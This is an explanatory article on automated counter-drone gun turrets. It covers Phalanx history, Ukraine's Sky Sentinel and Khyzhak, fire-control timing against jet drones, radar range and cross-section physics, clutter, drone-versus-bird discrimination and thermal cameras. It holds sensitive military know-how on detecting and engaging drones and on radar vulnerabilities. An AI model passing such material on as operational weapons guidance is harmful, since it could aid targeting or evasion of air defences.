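# Automated counter-drone gun turrets: detection, fire control and reliability

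## What these turrets are and how much time they have

An automated counter-drone turret is a gun on a powered mount that uses radar, cameras and software to find, follow and shoot down small unmanned aircraft at short range. The operator watches a screen instead of standing behind the gun, while a computer predicts where the drone will be when the bullets arrive and aims the barrel there. Armed forces use these turrets as the innermost layer of air defence, against anything that gets past the aircraft, missiles and jamming further out.

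Most current examples come from Ukraine. Sky Sentinel, a trailer-mounted turret with a heavy machine gun, protects cities from the long-range attack drones that Russia launches by the hundred. Kyiv now has more than twelve of these turrets. Khyzhak ("Predator") is a smaller turret that protects front-line troops from the small drones that target them.

### From Phalanx to the machine-gun turret

The idea is almost fifty years old. The US Navy tested the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun for shooting down anti-ship missiles, aboard USS Bigelow in 1977 and ordered the first production guns in 1978, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. The Phalanx was new because one machine did jobs that separate systems usually did: searching, judging the threat, tracking, firing, checking for a kill and ceasing fire. USS Coral Sea became the first ship to carry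 it in 1980. The current version weighs about six tonnes and fires 4,500 rounds a minute, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). At that rate, its 1,550-round magazine lasts about 20 seconds. That version, first installed in 1999, added a stabilised camera so the gun could also be used against small boats, helicopters and drones.

In June 2004 American commanders in Iraq asked for a weapon that could destroy mortar rounds in flight, and by April 2005 the Army had adapted the Phalanx naval gun and begun to field it. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives* (Bloodsworth, 2009) dates the first combat intercept by any Phalanx to March 2006, when the gun had been at sea for 26 years. On land the gun no longer worked alone. Bloodsworth's diagram shows several radars and acoustic sensors around a base feeding a command network, which sent the gun a track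 of the incoming round and permission to fire.

The new turrets still use that outside feed, but nearly everything else is smaller. Sky Sentinel carries an ordinary 12.7 mm machine gun, such as the M2 Browning, and relies on radar data from elsewhere. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) describes the rest as commercial off-the-shelf sensors and AI software, at a unit cost of $150,000. The main novelty is the software, which programmers have trained on example images to tell a drone from a bird. An inexpensive camera can now do part of the work that once needed a dedicated military radar on the mount.

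### Why guns came back

For decades most armies preferred missiles to guns because missiles reach further and seldom need a second shot. Against cheap drones, however, missiles are an expensive defence. Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 230 a day, according to *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. The article, published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet tied to the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, puts the price of a jet-powered attack drone at $100,000 to $200,000. A missile for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million (DroneXL, 2025), or 20 to 40 times as much. This ratio somewhat overstates the cost disadvantage, since a missile that saves a power station is worth its price and cheaper missiles than the Patriot exist. Supply is a tighter limit than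 price, because a defender who uses scarce missiles on drones will have none left for ballistic missiles, which machine guns cannot stop.

Jamming is cheaper still, and it works against drones that depend on a radio link or satellite navigation, but some drones now depend on neither. Pilots steer some of them through a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* calls physical interception one of the few effective answers to these drones. Long-range drones are also becoming less dependent on outside signals. In September 2026, *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026) relayed a monitoring channel's report that a new Russian jet drone could steer by images of the ground below, which Ukrainian officials had not yet confirmed. *Russian Geran-5 drone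 operates like miniature cruise missile* (NV, 2026) reports that military intelligence confirmed it in November, after taking apart a nearly intact drone and finding a module that compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain.

Interceptor drones and hand-aimed machine guns, two other cheap defences, have trouble with jet drones. Ukraine's fastest interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 km/h, too slow to chase down the new types, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*. Machine-gun crews get only moments to aim, and one commander told the paper that they cannot get a proper lock. The article attributes this to rounds that cannot match the drone's speed or altitude. Altitude may be a problem, but speed cannot be, because a heavy machine-gun bullet leaves the barrel at nearly 900 metres a second, about eight times the speed of the drone.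 The crew lacks time to aim, and a computer can save some of it. Crews need that help, since a third of the jet drones got through in October, according to a tally reported in Katola's *From laser to F-16 cannon* (2026).

Aiming faster does not let a gun shoot higher or farther. The newest jet drones can cruise at 5 or 6 km, far above the reach of any machine gun, so a turret has to be near the drone's target. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian air force reserve officer, says in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that the turrets stand near critical infrastructure because attacking drones come down low at the end of their flight.

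### The parts of a turret

The first part is the **search sensor**, usually a radar, which may stand kilometres away and serve several turrets at once. How well a radar detects a drone depends on the drone's *radar cross section*, which is how large it appears to radar, in square metres. A small quadcopter may measure about 0.01 square metres, much the same as a bird, while a person measures about 1. The drone's echo also has to stand out from *clutter*, the unwanted echoes from ground, buildings, trees, rain and birds. When a drone flies low over a wood, the radar receives its weak echo along with the strong echo of the treetops. *Micro-Doppler*, the small frequency shifts that moving parts cause in the echo, helps to separate drones from birds because a spinning propeller produces fast, regular shifts and a flapping wing produces slow ones.

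The **aiming cameras** sit on the turret. They are *passive electro-optical sensors*, meaning visible-light or thermal cameras that receive light or heat and emit nothing. A single camera measures direction well but distance badly, so a turret normally has a rangefinder too. Sky Sentinel's developers buy their targeting and rangefinding components abroad because Ukraine makes no substitute.

A **computer** takes in the radar data and camera pictures and drives the **powered mount**, which turns the gun through a full circle and raises and lowers it. The mount has to be stiff because a little play in it can cause a large miss. One *milliradian* is an angle that spans one metre at a distance of one kilometre. A bearing with one millimetre of slack, ten centimetres from the pivot, lets the barrel move by 10 milliradians, so at a kilometre the shot may land 10 metres off. Kabachynskyi, in *AI-Powered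 Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones*, reports that the Sky Sentinel engineers put the error from a millimetre of play at several dozen metres at range, which implies slack closer to the pivot or a longer shot.

The **gun** sits on the mount. Its *dispersion* is the spread of rounds fired at the same aiming point. With a dispersion of 2 milliradians, the rounds scatter over a circle about 2 metres wide at one kilometre. The *effective range* is the distance within which a weapon is expected to hit a stated target often enough to be useful, and it depends largely on dispersion and the size of the target. A buyer therefore needs to know which target a quoted range refers to. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian military now equipped with AI-enabled C-UAS turret* gives Khyzhak's 7.62 mm machine gun an effective range of up to 800 m "depending on target", and the range against a drone the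 size of a dinner plate will be shorter than that.

The last part is the **operator station**, a screen and controls that may be some distance from the gun. In *human-confirmed mode*, software finds and follows the target, and a person must approve each engagement, as the Khyzhak operator does by pressing one button. In *supervised autonomous mode*, software may fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A ship's crew may allow this when a missile is seconds away.

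### The engagement sequence

The *engagement sequence* consists of detecting, identifying and tracking the target, aiming, deciding whether to fire, and checking the result. On a turret like Sky Sentinel, it runs roughly as follows.

1. **Detection.** The search radar picks up an echo that might be an aircraft.
2. **Identification.** Software, a person or both establish what the object is, and above all that it is not a bird or a friendly aircraft.
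3. **Tracking.** The computer builds a *track*, a running estimate of one object's position and velocity, from repeated detections. Three radar fixes a second apart, each 50 m further along a line, make a simple track of something flying at 180 km/h.
4. **Aiming.** The computer calculates where to point the gun, and the mount turns it there.
5. **Decision to fire.** A person approves the shot, or the software fires within limits that people have set beforehand.
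6. **Checking the result.** Camera or radar shows whether the drone is falling, and the turret fires again or moves on to the next target.

The steps overlap. A radar usually has a track before anyone can identify the object, since the cameras must first be pointed at it. *Cueing* means using one sensor's track to point another sensor or the gun. For example, if the radar detects something 2 km to the north-east, the camera can turn there and zoom in without searching the whole sky. *Sensor fusion* means combining measurements from several sensors into one track or identification, for instance the distance measured by the radar and the much finer direction measured by the camera.

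*Fire control* is the calculation and pointing needed for the rounds and the target to reach the same place at the same time. Most of it is finding the *lead*, which is how far ahead of a moving target the gun must aim. If a jet drone crosses in front of the turret at 111 metres a second and the bullet takes one second to arrive, the lead is 111 metres, or about thirty drone lengths. Sky Sentinel fires conventional unguided bullets, so the aim cannot be corrected once a round has left the barrel. Even with a good lead, an engagement may fail. The *kill probability* is the chance that one engagement, with a stated number of rounds, stops the target. At a kill probability of 0.5 with 50 rounds, half of all 50-round engagements leave the drone flying. A buyer can learn very little from a kill probability quoted without the number of rounds.

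### What they shoot at

The targets fall into three classes, and they differ enough that success against one says little about another.

The smallest are *first-person-view (FPV) drones*, which a pilot flies through the drone's own camera, by radio or fibre-optic cable. They are commonly 20 to 50 cm across and fly at about 100 km/h, though the figures vary considerably with the model and its load. They can turn sharply, and their small size makes them hard to hit.

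*Shahed-type drones* are one-way attack aircraft with a wingspan of about 2.5 metres, driven by a propeller or, in newer versions, a jet. Iran designed the original, and Russia builds its own under the name Geran. The propeller version flies at less than 200 km/h, according to the Kyiv Post, and 185 km/h is a reasonable working estimate.

The jet versions make up the third class. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components*, lists the Geran-4 at 3.5 m long and 3 m across the wings, with a top speed of 500 km/h. For the newest Geran-5, NV's report of the November teardown gives a length of 4 m, a span of 3 m, a cruising speed above 450 km/h and up to 1,000 km/h in the final dive. UNITED24 Media's *Geran-5* gives a maximum of 600 km/h and describes a shape closer to a cruise missile than to the delta-winged Shahed. Published speeds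 for jet drones in general also differ. Meduza's *Kyiv starts installing turrets to defend against jet-powered drones* (2026) puts them at three to four times the speed of conventional drones, which would be 555 to 740 km/h. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) gives about 400 km/h, a little over twice the propeller speed. This is the safer figure for level flight.

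Jet-powered drones have gone from rare to common within months. They made up about 15% of the long-range attack drones in June 2026, an industry representative told Janes. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes the air force spokesman as saying that Russia used five times as many in July. In September they accounted for 1,935 (42%) of the 4,657 Shahed-type drones that the ministry counted as intercepted. Turrets' records from 2025 come almost entirely from engagements with slower drones.

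### The time budget

Sky Sentinel's maximum range is secret, so suppose a turret can hit targets up to 1,000 m away and the drone flies straight at it. A propeller Shahed at 185 km/h covers 51 metres a second and crosses that last kilometre in about 19 seconds. A jet drone at 400 km/h covers 111 metres a second and crosses it in 9.

The steps before the first shot use up part of that time. For example, if identification takes 2 seconds, turning the gun takes 1 second, and a person takes 2 seconds to look and approve, the gun fires after 5 seconds. The propeller drone is then about 740 m away, and the first bullets, after nearly a second of flight, meet it at about 690 m. That leaves about 13 seconds to correct the aim and fire again. The jet drone is already at 440 m when the gun fires, the bullets reach it at about 390 m, and 3.5 seconds remain. The jet is only a little over twice as fast,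 but it leaves about a quarter of the time for correction because preparation takes the same 5 seconds against either drone.

| Drone speed | Time over the last 1,000 m | Left after 5 s of preparation | Where preparation must begin for the gun to be ready at 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h (propeller Shahed) | 19 s | 14 s | 1,260 m |
| 400 km/h (jet, level flight) | 9 s | 4 s | 1,560 m |
| 600 km/h (Geran-5, maximum speed) | 6 s | 1 s | 1,830 m |
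| 1,000 km/h (Geran-5, final dive) | 3.6 s | none | 2,390 m |

The last column shows the benefit of an outside radar. If it provides a good track early enough, identification, turning and even approval can happen before the drone comes within range, and the gun gets the whole 9 seconds. Kabachynskyi reports that Sky Sentinel can hit targets moving at 800 km/h. Such a target crosses the kilometre in 4.5 seconds, so the claim can hold only if nearly all of these steps are finished before it comes within range. A test officer should ask how far away the target was when the radar track began.

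The drones' speed in the final seconds is uncertain. Khrapchynskyi says that attacking drones slow down to steer onto the target, and cites one that lost speed as it approached a bridge in Kyiv. Military intelligence's figure of 1,000 km/h is for a steep dive. Both can be true of different attacks, and a turret that can easily handle a slowing drone may not get a shot at one in a steep dive.

An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, but it is so small that the sensors may not detect it until it is, say, 300 m away. That leaves the turret about 11 seconds, hardly more than it has against a jet.

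These calculations assume one drone. *Saturation* means that more targets arrive than a defence can engage in the time available, and jet drones can cause it without a swarm. If two fly side by side at 400 km/h and a single turret starts preparing when they are 1,000 m away, it has 4 seconds to hit the first, check that it is falling, swing to the second and hit that too.

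## Detecting small drones with radar

A turret gets its full nine seconds against a jet drone over the last kilometre only if the radar is already tracking the drone when it is about 1.5 km away. How early tracking can begin depends on the drone's size and height, any obstacles between it and the radar, and the number of birds in the air. Suppliers often give only a single detection range, so buyers have to work out which conditions it assumes.

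### Range, speed and direction

A radar measures range by transmitting radio waves and timing the echo. Radio waves travel at 300,000 km a second, so the echo from a drone 1 km away returns after 6.7 microseconds. Many drone-detection radars transmit continuously and repeatedly sweep the frequency upwards. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency, and the difference between the transmitted and returning frequencies gives the delay and therefore the range. A wider sweep lets the radar distinguish objects that are closer together in range, and a sweep of 150 MHz can separate two objects about 1 m apart. Coluccia, Parisi and Fascista (2020), in *Detection and Classification of Multirotor Drones in Radar Sensor Networks*, consider continuous-wave radars the most cost-effective choice for drones, particularly where a site needs several radars.

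A radar measures a drone's speed from the *Doppler shift*, the change in frequency that a moving object causes in the echo. The shift is 2v ÷ λ, where v is the speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. At 24 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 mm, so a drone approaching at 10 metres a second shifts the echo by 1,600 Hz. Only motion along the line between radar and drone causes a shift, so a drone crossing that line at right angles causes none.

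Direction is the least accurate of the three measurements. The radar either records where its beam was pointing or compares the echo's arrival at several receiving antennas. An error of 2 degrees (35 milliradians) is 35 m at a distance of 1 km.

In a field test, Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues (2025, *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection*) put a commercial flat-panel radar on a 10 m mast and flew a six-rotor drone around it, recording the drone's true position with an accurate onboard satellite receiver. The radar's specifications give a range resolution of 1 m and an angular accuracy of ±2 degrees. It tracked the drone for the whole flight and updated the position four times a second, but the positions were wrong by 26 m on average. Beyond about 800 m the errors grew sharply, and some exceeded 150 m. The researchers suspect that the radar's software sometimes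 kept to the path it had predicted for the drone when the drone turned or slowed.

Discarding everything beyond 800 m and keeping only the longest track cut the average error to 21 m, but the remaining data covered only 77% of the flight. A 2-degree error in direction at 600 m is also 21 m, so direction probably accounts for most of the error. This accuracy is enough to point a camera but far too coarse to aim a gun. The drone flew mostly straight legs at a steady speed, and errors would probably be larger for an FPV drone that weaves.

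### The radar range equation

The maximum range follows from the power that reaches the target and the power that comes back. The transmitter sends out a power P, in watts. The antenna concentrates it into a beam, and the *gain* G is how many times stronger the beam is than if the same power went equally in all directions. At a distance R the beam has spread out, and each square metre there receives P × G ÷ (4πR²). The target reflects as much of this as its radar cross section, σ, would intercept. The reflected power spreads out over 4πR² again on the way back, and the antenna collects it over an effective area of G × λ² ÷ 4π. If S is the weakest echo, in watts, that the receiver can pick out of the noise, the maximum range R, in metres, is given by

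R⁴ = (P × G² × λ² × σ) ÷ ((4π)³ × S)

R appears to the fourth power because the wave spreads out both on the way to the target and on the way back. Detection range therefore grows with the fourth root of radar cross section. The fourth root of 0.01 is 0.32, so a radar that detects a target of 1 square metre at 10 km detects one of 0.01 square metres at 3.2 km. Doubling the range takes sixteen times as much transmitted power.

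Лахтирь, Бушма and Волков (2026), in *Оцінка дальності виявлення малорозмірних безпілотних літальних апаратів радіолокаційними засобами*, apply the radar equation to the ASR-9, an airport radar with a transmitted power of 1.1 million watts, a gain of 34 decibels (about 2,500) and a frequency of 2.8 GHz. These parameters give a range of about 224 km for a target with a radar cross-section of 1 square metre and 71 km for one of 0.01 square metres. Both are theoretical maximums, because the equation leaves out the curve of the Earth, obstacles and unwanted echoes. A drone flying at 100 m, for example, would be below the horizon at 71 km.

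### How large drones appear

Objects with outlines of similar size can have very different radar cross sections. In *Enhancement of the measurement method for the radar cross section*, Popov, Vorobiov and colleagues (2026) calibrated their equipment at about 9.4 GHz with a metal ball 99 mm across and a flat metal plate 99 mm square. The ball's cross section is 0.0086 square metres, while the plate's is 1.4 square metres when it faces the radar squarely, about 160 times as large. A drone has flat surfaces, edges and metal corners that reflect strongly in some directions and weakly in others, so its cross section changes as it turns.

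Researchers usually measure a drone's radar cross section, which describes how strongly it reflects radar, in a room lined with material that absorbs radio waves. In *Compact-Range RCS Measurements and Modeling of Small Drones* (2019), a turntable rotated each drone through a full circle while the equipment recorded the echo every 2 degrees. For *Radar Cross Section Based Statistical Recognition of UAVs at Microwave Frequencies* (2021), researchers also measured the background to separate its echo from the drone's. *Evaluating the radar cross section of the commercial IRIS drone* reports values between −18 and −1 decibels (0.016 and 0.8 square metres) for a quadcopter at 1 to 4 GHz. On this scale, 0 decibels is 1 square metre, and each drop of 10 decibels divides the area by ten.

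A drone's radar cross section varies more in flight. Dickerson and colleagues recorded values from 0.0066 to 0.55 square metres for their six-rotor drone at about 16 GHz, with an average of 0.12. The highest values came from angles at which a surface reflected the signal straight back. *A Unified RCS Modeling of Typical Targets for 3GPP ISAC Channel Standardization* (2025) found a similar pattern in the laboratory at 10 and 28 GHz, where a drone with a rectangular body reflected most strongly from the front, back and two sides. Popov and colleagues measured a drone engine by itself and found that its cross section varied from 0.001 to 0.45 square metres with the angle. They warn that this variation can make a radar lose its track.

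Open figures for the Shahed are harder to find. In *Research on the Characteristics of Radar Detectability of Russian Air Attack Weapons*, Zavadsky and Biloborodov (2026) simulated the Shahed-136 and the jet-driven Geran-3, using dimensions and material properties taken from captured and wrecked weapons. Radar cross section varied strongly with viewing angle across the weapons they studied. The nearest usable numbers come from Лахтирь and colleagues' simulation of an aircraft with a 2 m wingspan at 2.8 GHz. Its average cross section was 0.02 to 0.15 square metres from the front or back and 1.6 to 2.6 square metres from the side. These figures are only a rough guide, because the model had a straight wing and a perfectly conducting skin, while the Shahed has a swept wing and a body that is not solid metal.

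| Target | Frequency | Radar cross section (m²) | Range compared with a 1 m² target |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS quadcopter, lowest to highest | 1–4 GHz | 0.016–0.8 | 35–94% |
| Six-rotor drone in flight, average | 16 GHz | 0.12 | 59% |
| Fixed-wing drone, 2 m span, front or back (simulated) | 2.8 GHz | 0.02–0.15 | 38–62% |
| Fixed-wing drone, 2 m span, side (simulated) | 2.8 GHz | 1.6–2.6 | 112–126% |

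An attack drone flies towards its target, so a radar beside the target receives a weak echo from the drone's front. A radar some distance to one side of the expected route gets a stronger echo, which is one reason for a site to use more than one radar.

A small aircraft can also return a strong echo if it carries a radar reflector. Zavadsky and Biloborodov examined the reflectors that Russia fits to decoy drones such as the Parody to overload air defences. A turret that ranks targets by radar cross section alone could waste time on a decoy.

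### Horizon, buildings and trees

Radio waves bend slightly around the Earth, and a standard approximation puts the radar horizon, in kilometres, at 4.1 × (√h + √H), where h is the height of the antenna and H is the height of the drone, both in metres. For an antenna on a 10 m mast and a drone at 50 m, that gives 42 km. The horizon limits long-range radars, but a radar that supplies data to turrets rarely needs to detect drones that far away.

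Trees and buildings matter much more. Suppose the same radar stands 500 m from a row of trees 20 m tall. The line of sight over the treetops rises by 2 m for every 100 m, so a drone flying at 50 m stays hidden until it is 2 km away. A propeller Shahed then takes 39 seconds to arrive and a jet drone 18. The turret needs the jet to be tracked by 1,560 m, so the radar has 440 m of flight, or 4 seconds, to detect it, confirm the track and pass it on. A 20 m mast would clear the obstruction and restore most of the lost warning time. Buyers should test a radar at the site where it will stand, and in both summer and winter if the trees lose their leaves.

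### Clutter and hovering drones

Even with a clear view of the drone, the radar also receives echoes from the ground. At 1 km, a beam 2 degrees wide is 35 m across. If the radar divides range into 1 m steps, each step contains 35 square metres of ground. If each square metre of ground reflects as much as a small quadcopter with a radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres, the ground echo is 35 times as strong as the echo from the quadcopter in the same step.

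Radars remove most clutter by filtering out echoes from stationary objects. The simplest filter subtracts each echo from the next one. A wall returns the same echo both times, so its echoes cancel out, but a moving drone's echo changes in between, which leaves a signal. The strength of this signal is proportional to |sin(πfT)|, where f is the Doppler shift and T is the time between the two echoes. A target with no Doppler shift cancels out completely, whatever its size.

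A hovering drone is hard to detect because its body has no Doppler shift. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists separating hovering drones from static objects among radar's main weaknesses. Slow drones are also hard to detect, because leaves and branches move too. The radar in the 2025 field test can detect movement as slow as 0.15 metres a second, but at that setting it will also pick up trees on a windy day. Raising the minimum speed to 2 metres a second will filter out the trees but also slow drones.

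Fast drones can also pass through this gap briefly. For example, a drone that flies past a radar at 30 metres a second, 500 m away at its closest point, has a speed towards or away from the radar of less than 2 metres a second for about 2 seconds. The software has to predict the drone's position during that time to maintain the track. The interruption is short for Shahed-type drones, which have fixed wings and cannot hover, but a quadcopter pilot can prolong it by hovering.

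### Telling drones from birds

Micro-Doppler helps detect a hovering drone because its propellers are still turning. The tip of a 13 cm blade turning 100 times a second moves at 82 metres a second. At 24 GHz, it shifts the echo's frequency by up to 13,000 Hz, up as the blade approaches and down as it recedes, while the body causes little or no shift. On a plot of speed against time, a drone appears as one strong line for the body with a band of fainter lines or flashes on both sides, while a bird appears as a line with a slow ripple.

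For *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, Rahman and Robertson (2018) pointed a 24 GHz and a 94 GHz radar out of a laboratory window in St Andrews, Scotland, and recorded three drones between 35 and 90 cm wide. Falconers also flew four birds of prey between perches in view of the radars, from a small owl to an eagle with a 175 cm wingspan. Both radars showed the propellers and the wingbeats clearly, and the fastest birds beat their wings about 10 times a second. The radars sampled too slowly to capture individual blade flashes in most recordings, but the blades still spread the drone's echo into a wide band that no bird produced. The flights took place within about 170 m, beyond which trees and ground interfered. The experiment showed that drone and bird echoes differ, but it did not measure how often a radar would confuse them at the distances a turret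 needs.

The propeller echo that distinguishes a drone from a bird is faint, which makes it hard to detect at long range. For a small quadcopter, Rahman and Robertson found that it was about 30 decibels weaker than the body echo, or a thousandth as strong. By the fourth-root rule, a radar equally sensitive to both echoes could detect the propellers only out to about 18% of the range at which it could detect the body. A radar that detects a quadcopter at 3 km might therefore be unable to distinguish it from a bird until it is about 530 m away. Longer observation can recover some of the difference, but a radar will normally identify a drone at a shorter range than it detects one.

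*μDopplerTag* (2026) shows how a drone's radar signature can differ between the laboratory and the field. Indoors, a hovering drone produced narrow, steady lines. Outdoors, the drone's own movement shifted the lines, and the main Doppler shift vanished whenever the drone changed from approaching to receding. Signatures were stronger at closer range, and all of those outdoor flights took place within 20 m of a 3.35 GHz radar.

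The accuracy of radar in classifying small drones depends on signal strength and observation time. *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* tested classification with 500 examples of each class at each signal level, using half-second windows in which a bird beat its wings four times and every type of drone completed at least 80 rotor cycles. The software distinguished birds from drones about 95% of the time when the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise, and 99% of the time when it was about 300 times as strong. It was much worse at telling drone types apart, and its accuracy among three types levelled off near 63%. Radar of this kind can help to rule out a bird, but a turret cannot rely on it to recognise a friendly drone.

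Shortening the time a radar observes a target hurts recognition of birds more than recognition of drones. In 50 milliseconds, a propeller turning 160 times a second completes eight turns, while a wing beating eight times a second completes less than half a beat. Software may then have to identify a bird by the absence of propeller lines, but a distant drone also lacks them.

Radar can also tell drones from birds by their flight paths. *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* describes software that does this using a target's movement over a series of radar positions. To label the training data, a camera pointed by the radar confirmed what each target was. This method needs no propeller echo, but the radar must first track the target for some time. Jet drones have no external propeller to produce that echo, but their speed alone may distinguish them from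 birds, since no bird cruises at 400 km/h.

### Choosing a radar

With the same power and gain, a radar's range grows with the square root of its wavelength, so lower frequencies reach farther. Rahman and Robertson calculated that a low-power 24 GHz radar would detect a target of 0.01 square metres at about 700 m, compared with 380 m for a similar radar at 94 GHz. Higher frequencies show propellers more clearly and need smaller antennas. A beam 2 degrees wide needs an antenna roughly 3 m across at 3 GHz, half a metre at 16 GHz and 9 cm at 94 GHz. Rain weakens higher frequencies more. Fog has little effect at low frequencies and short distances. At 2.8 GHz, the absorption that Лахтирь and colleagues assume for dense fog cuts a 3 km range by only 3 or 4%, though it cuts their longest ranges by more than half.

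A rotating antenna covers the full circle with one radar but looks at each direction only briefly. If it turns once a second with a beam 2 degrees wide, the beam stays on a drone for less than 6 milliseconds. That is too short to capture a wingbeat, and many propellers barely complete half a turn in that time. A flat panel steers its beam electronically, so it can return to a drone several times a second or stay on it for longer. The panel in the 2025 field test covers 120 degrees, so a full circle takes three of them. Both types may leave a gap overhead, which matters because jet drones can dive steeply. Buyers need to know how high the coverage reaches and which other radar covers the rest.

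**Update rate.** A jet drone at 400 km/h moves 28 m between updates if the radar provides four a second, and 111 m if it provides one. Software commonly waits for several detections before it declares a track. If it needs three more after the first, the drone covers 83 m in that time at four updates a second and 333 m at one. A radar panel that returns often to one drone has less time to search for others.

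**Missed drones and false alarms.** The radar compares every echo with a threshold. Raising the threshold lets less noise through but misses more drones with weak echoes. A radar that checks 2,000 steps of range in 60 directions four times a second makes 480,000 checks a second. If noise crosses the threshold once in a million checks, the radar produces about 1,700 false detections an hour. In the standard model of receiver noise, raising the threshold by about half cuts this to roughly one an hour and shortens the range by only about a tenth. Requiring several detections in a row removes most of the remaining false detections.

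Birds are a harder problem, since a threshold high enough to remove them would also remove small drones. If 500 birds a day pass a site and the software recognises 95% of them, 25 a day still appear as drones, or five a day if it recognises 99%. If one hostile drone a week approaches the site, almost every alarm would be a bird, and the operators would learn to doubt the radar. A buyer needs to know the false alarm rate at a site with a similar number of birds, and operators need to check each target with a camera before anyone approves a shot.

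A radar's range also depends heavily on the probability of detection for which it is quoted. For a target whose echo fluctuates at random, textbooks give the chance of detection in a single look as D = F^(1 ÷ (1 + s)), where F is the chance of a false alarm per check and s is the average signal-to-noise ratio. With F at one in a million, a 50% chance of detection needs a ratio of about 19 and a 90% chance needs about 130. The echo has to be nearly seven times as strong, so by the fourth-root rule the drone has to be at 62% of the distance. A radar with a range of 3 km at 50% therefore has a range of about 1.9 km at 90%.

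### The cost of transmitting

A radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. Someone with a suitable receiver can usually detect the radar from much further away than the radar can detect a drone, because the signal spreads out only on its way to the receiver, while a drone's echo has spread out on the way there and back and comes from a small target.

Both sides in Ukraine have reason to look for radars. Militarnyi's *Kamikaze drones hit elements of the Russian 48Ya6-K1 Podlet radar* reports a strike on a type of radar that Russia built to detect low-flying threats such as cruise missiles and drones. Army Recognition's *Ukraine targets rare Russian high-tech Nebo-U long-range radar station* relays a report that seven drones put a $100 million radar out of service in April 2024. The attackers may have found these large radars from photographs rather than from their transmissions. UNN's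 *A Russian "Shahed" drone was found to contain a component* describes a more direct threat. Photographs of the wreckage appear to show an antenna for detecting air defence radars. Officials had not confirmed the find, and the part might report a radar's position rather than steer the drone to it.

If several turrets share a radar, losing it affects all of them. A defender can keep the radar away from the gun and its crew, use several radars in turn, or switch one on only after another sensor gives warning. The last option reduces the radar's exposure but takes longer, because the radar then has to find the drone and build a track from scratch. Cameras transmit nothing, but they search the sky much more slowly than radar.

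### Questions for a supplier who quotes one range

- What was the radar cross section of the target, at what frequency and from which side? A range of 5 km for 1 square metre means 1.6 km for 0.01.
- What was the chance of detection at that range, and was it for a single look or a confirmed track?
- At what range does the radar identify the target as a drone and not a bird? If the supplier has no separate figure, the quoted one is probably for detection alone.
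- How high were the antenna and the drone, and was the background open water, a field, a wood or a town?
- Was the drone approaching, crossing or hovering? A range for a drone flying straight at the radar says little about one that has stopped.
- How many false alarms a day did the radar produce at the same setting, and how many birds were there?
- How often did the radar update the track at that range, with how many other targets in view?
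- Did anyone measure the range in flight, with which drone and over how many flights? A calculation may be correct and still of little use, as the 71 km for a quadcopter-sized target on an airport radar shows.

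## Detecting and identifying drones with passive cameras

A camera emits nothing, so unlike a radar, it does not reveal the turret's position. It can also detect drones that radio receivers cannot, because they send no radio signal, such as those on fibre-optic cables. *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (Ding, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists this limit of radio receivers alongside radar's trouble with small, slow targets. But a camera depends on the weather, covers little sky at a useful resolution and measures distance poorly. Most turrets therefore search with radar and use cameras to identify the target and aim.

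### Visible light and heat

A visible-light camera records the light that a drone reflects. By day, a drone against the sky is usually a dark shape, because its shaded underside faces the camera. Against trees or buildings, it is one small patch among many. At night, the camera needs a searchlight or lights on the drone.

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off according to their temperature, so it works in darkness. A drone appears as a bright or dark spot, depending on whether it is warmer or cooler than its background. In small electric drones the battery is a bigger source of heat than the motors, according to an earlier experiment cited in *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (Svanström, Alonso-Fernandez and Englund, 2022). A Shahed's engine is much hotter, but it is at the rear, where a camera beside the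 drone's target has the worst view of it.

Thermal cameras work in one of two bands. Mid-wave cameras (3 to 5 micrometres) have a longer range and are less affected by the atmosphere, but they usually need cooling equipment that can be heavy, bulky and expensive, according to DSIAC's *Thermal Imaging of Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (sUAVs)*. Long-wave cameras (8 to 14 micrometres) can work without cooling, which makes them lighter and cheaper.

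How well a thermal camera can pick out a drone depends as much on the background as on the drone. *Comparison of midwave versus longwave intensity signatures for infrared search and track* (Fudala, Short and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a 35 cm quadcopter hovered about 3 m from calibrated cameras on a warm morning in Memphis. In the long-wave band, the drone's apparent temperature differed from a clear sky by about 10 degrees Celsius, from a cloudy sky by 8 or 9, and from land by only 1.6 to 3.3. The drone appeared cooler than the land, although it had been standing in the sun. A drone can vanish from the thermal image when it and its background reach the same apparent temperature. This is called *thermal crossover*, and it is most common around sunrise and sunset, when the ground is warming or cooling quickly.

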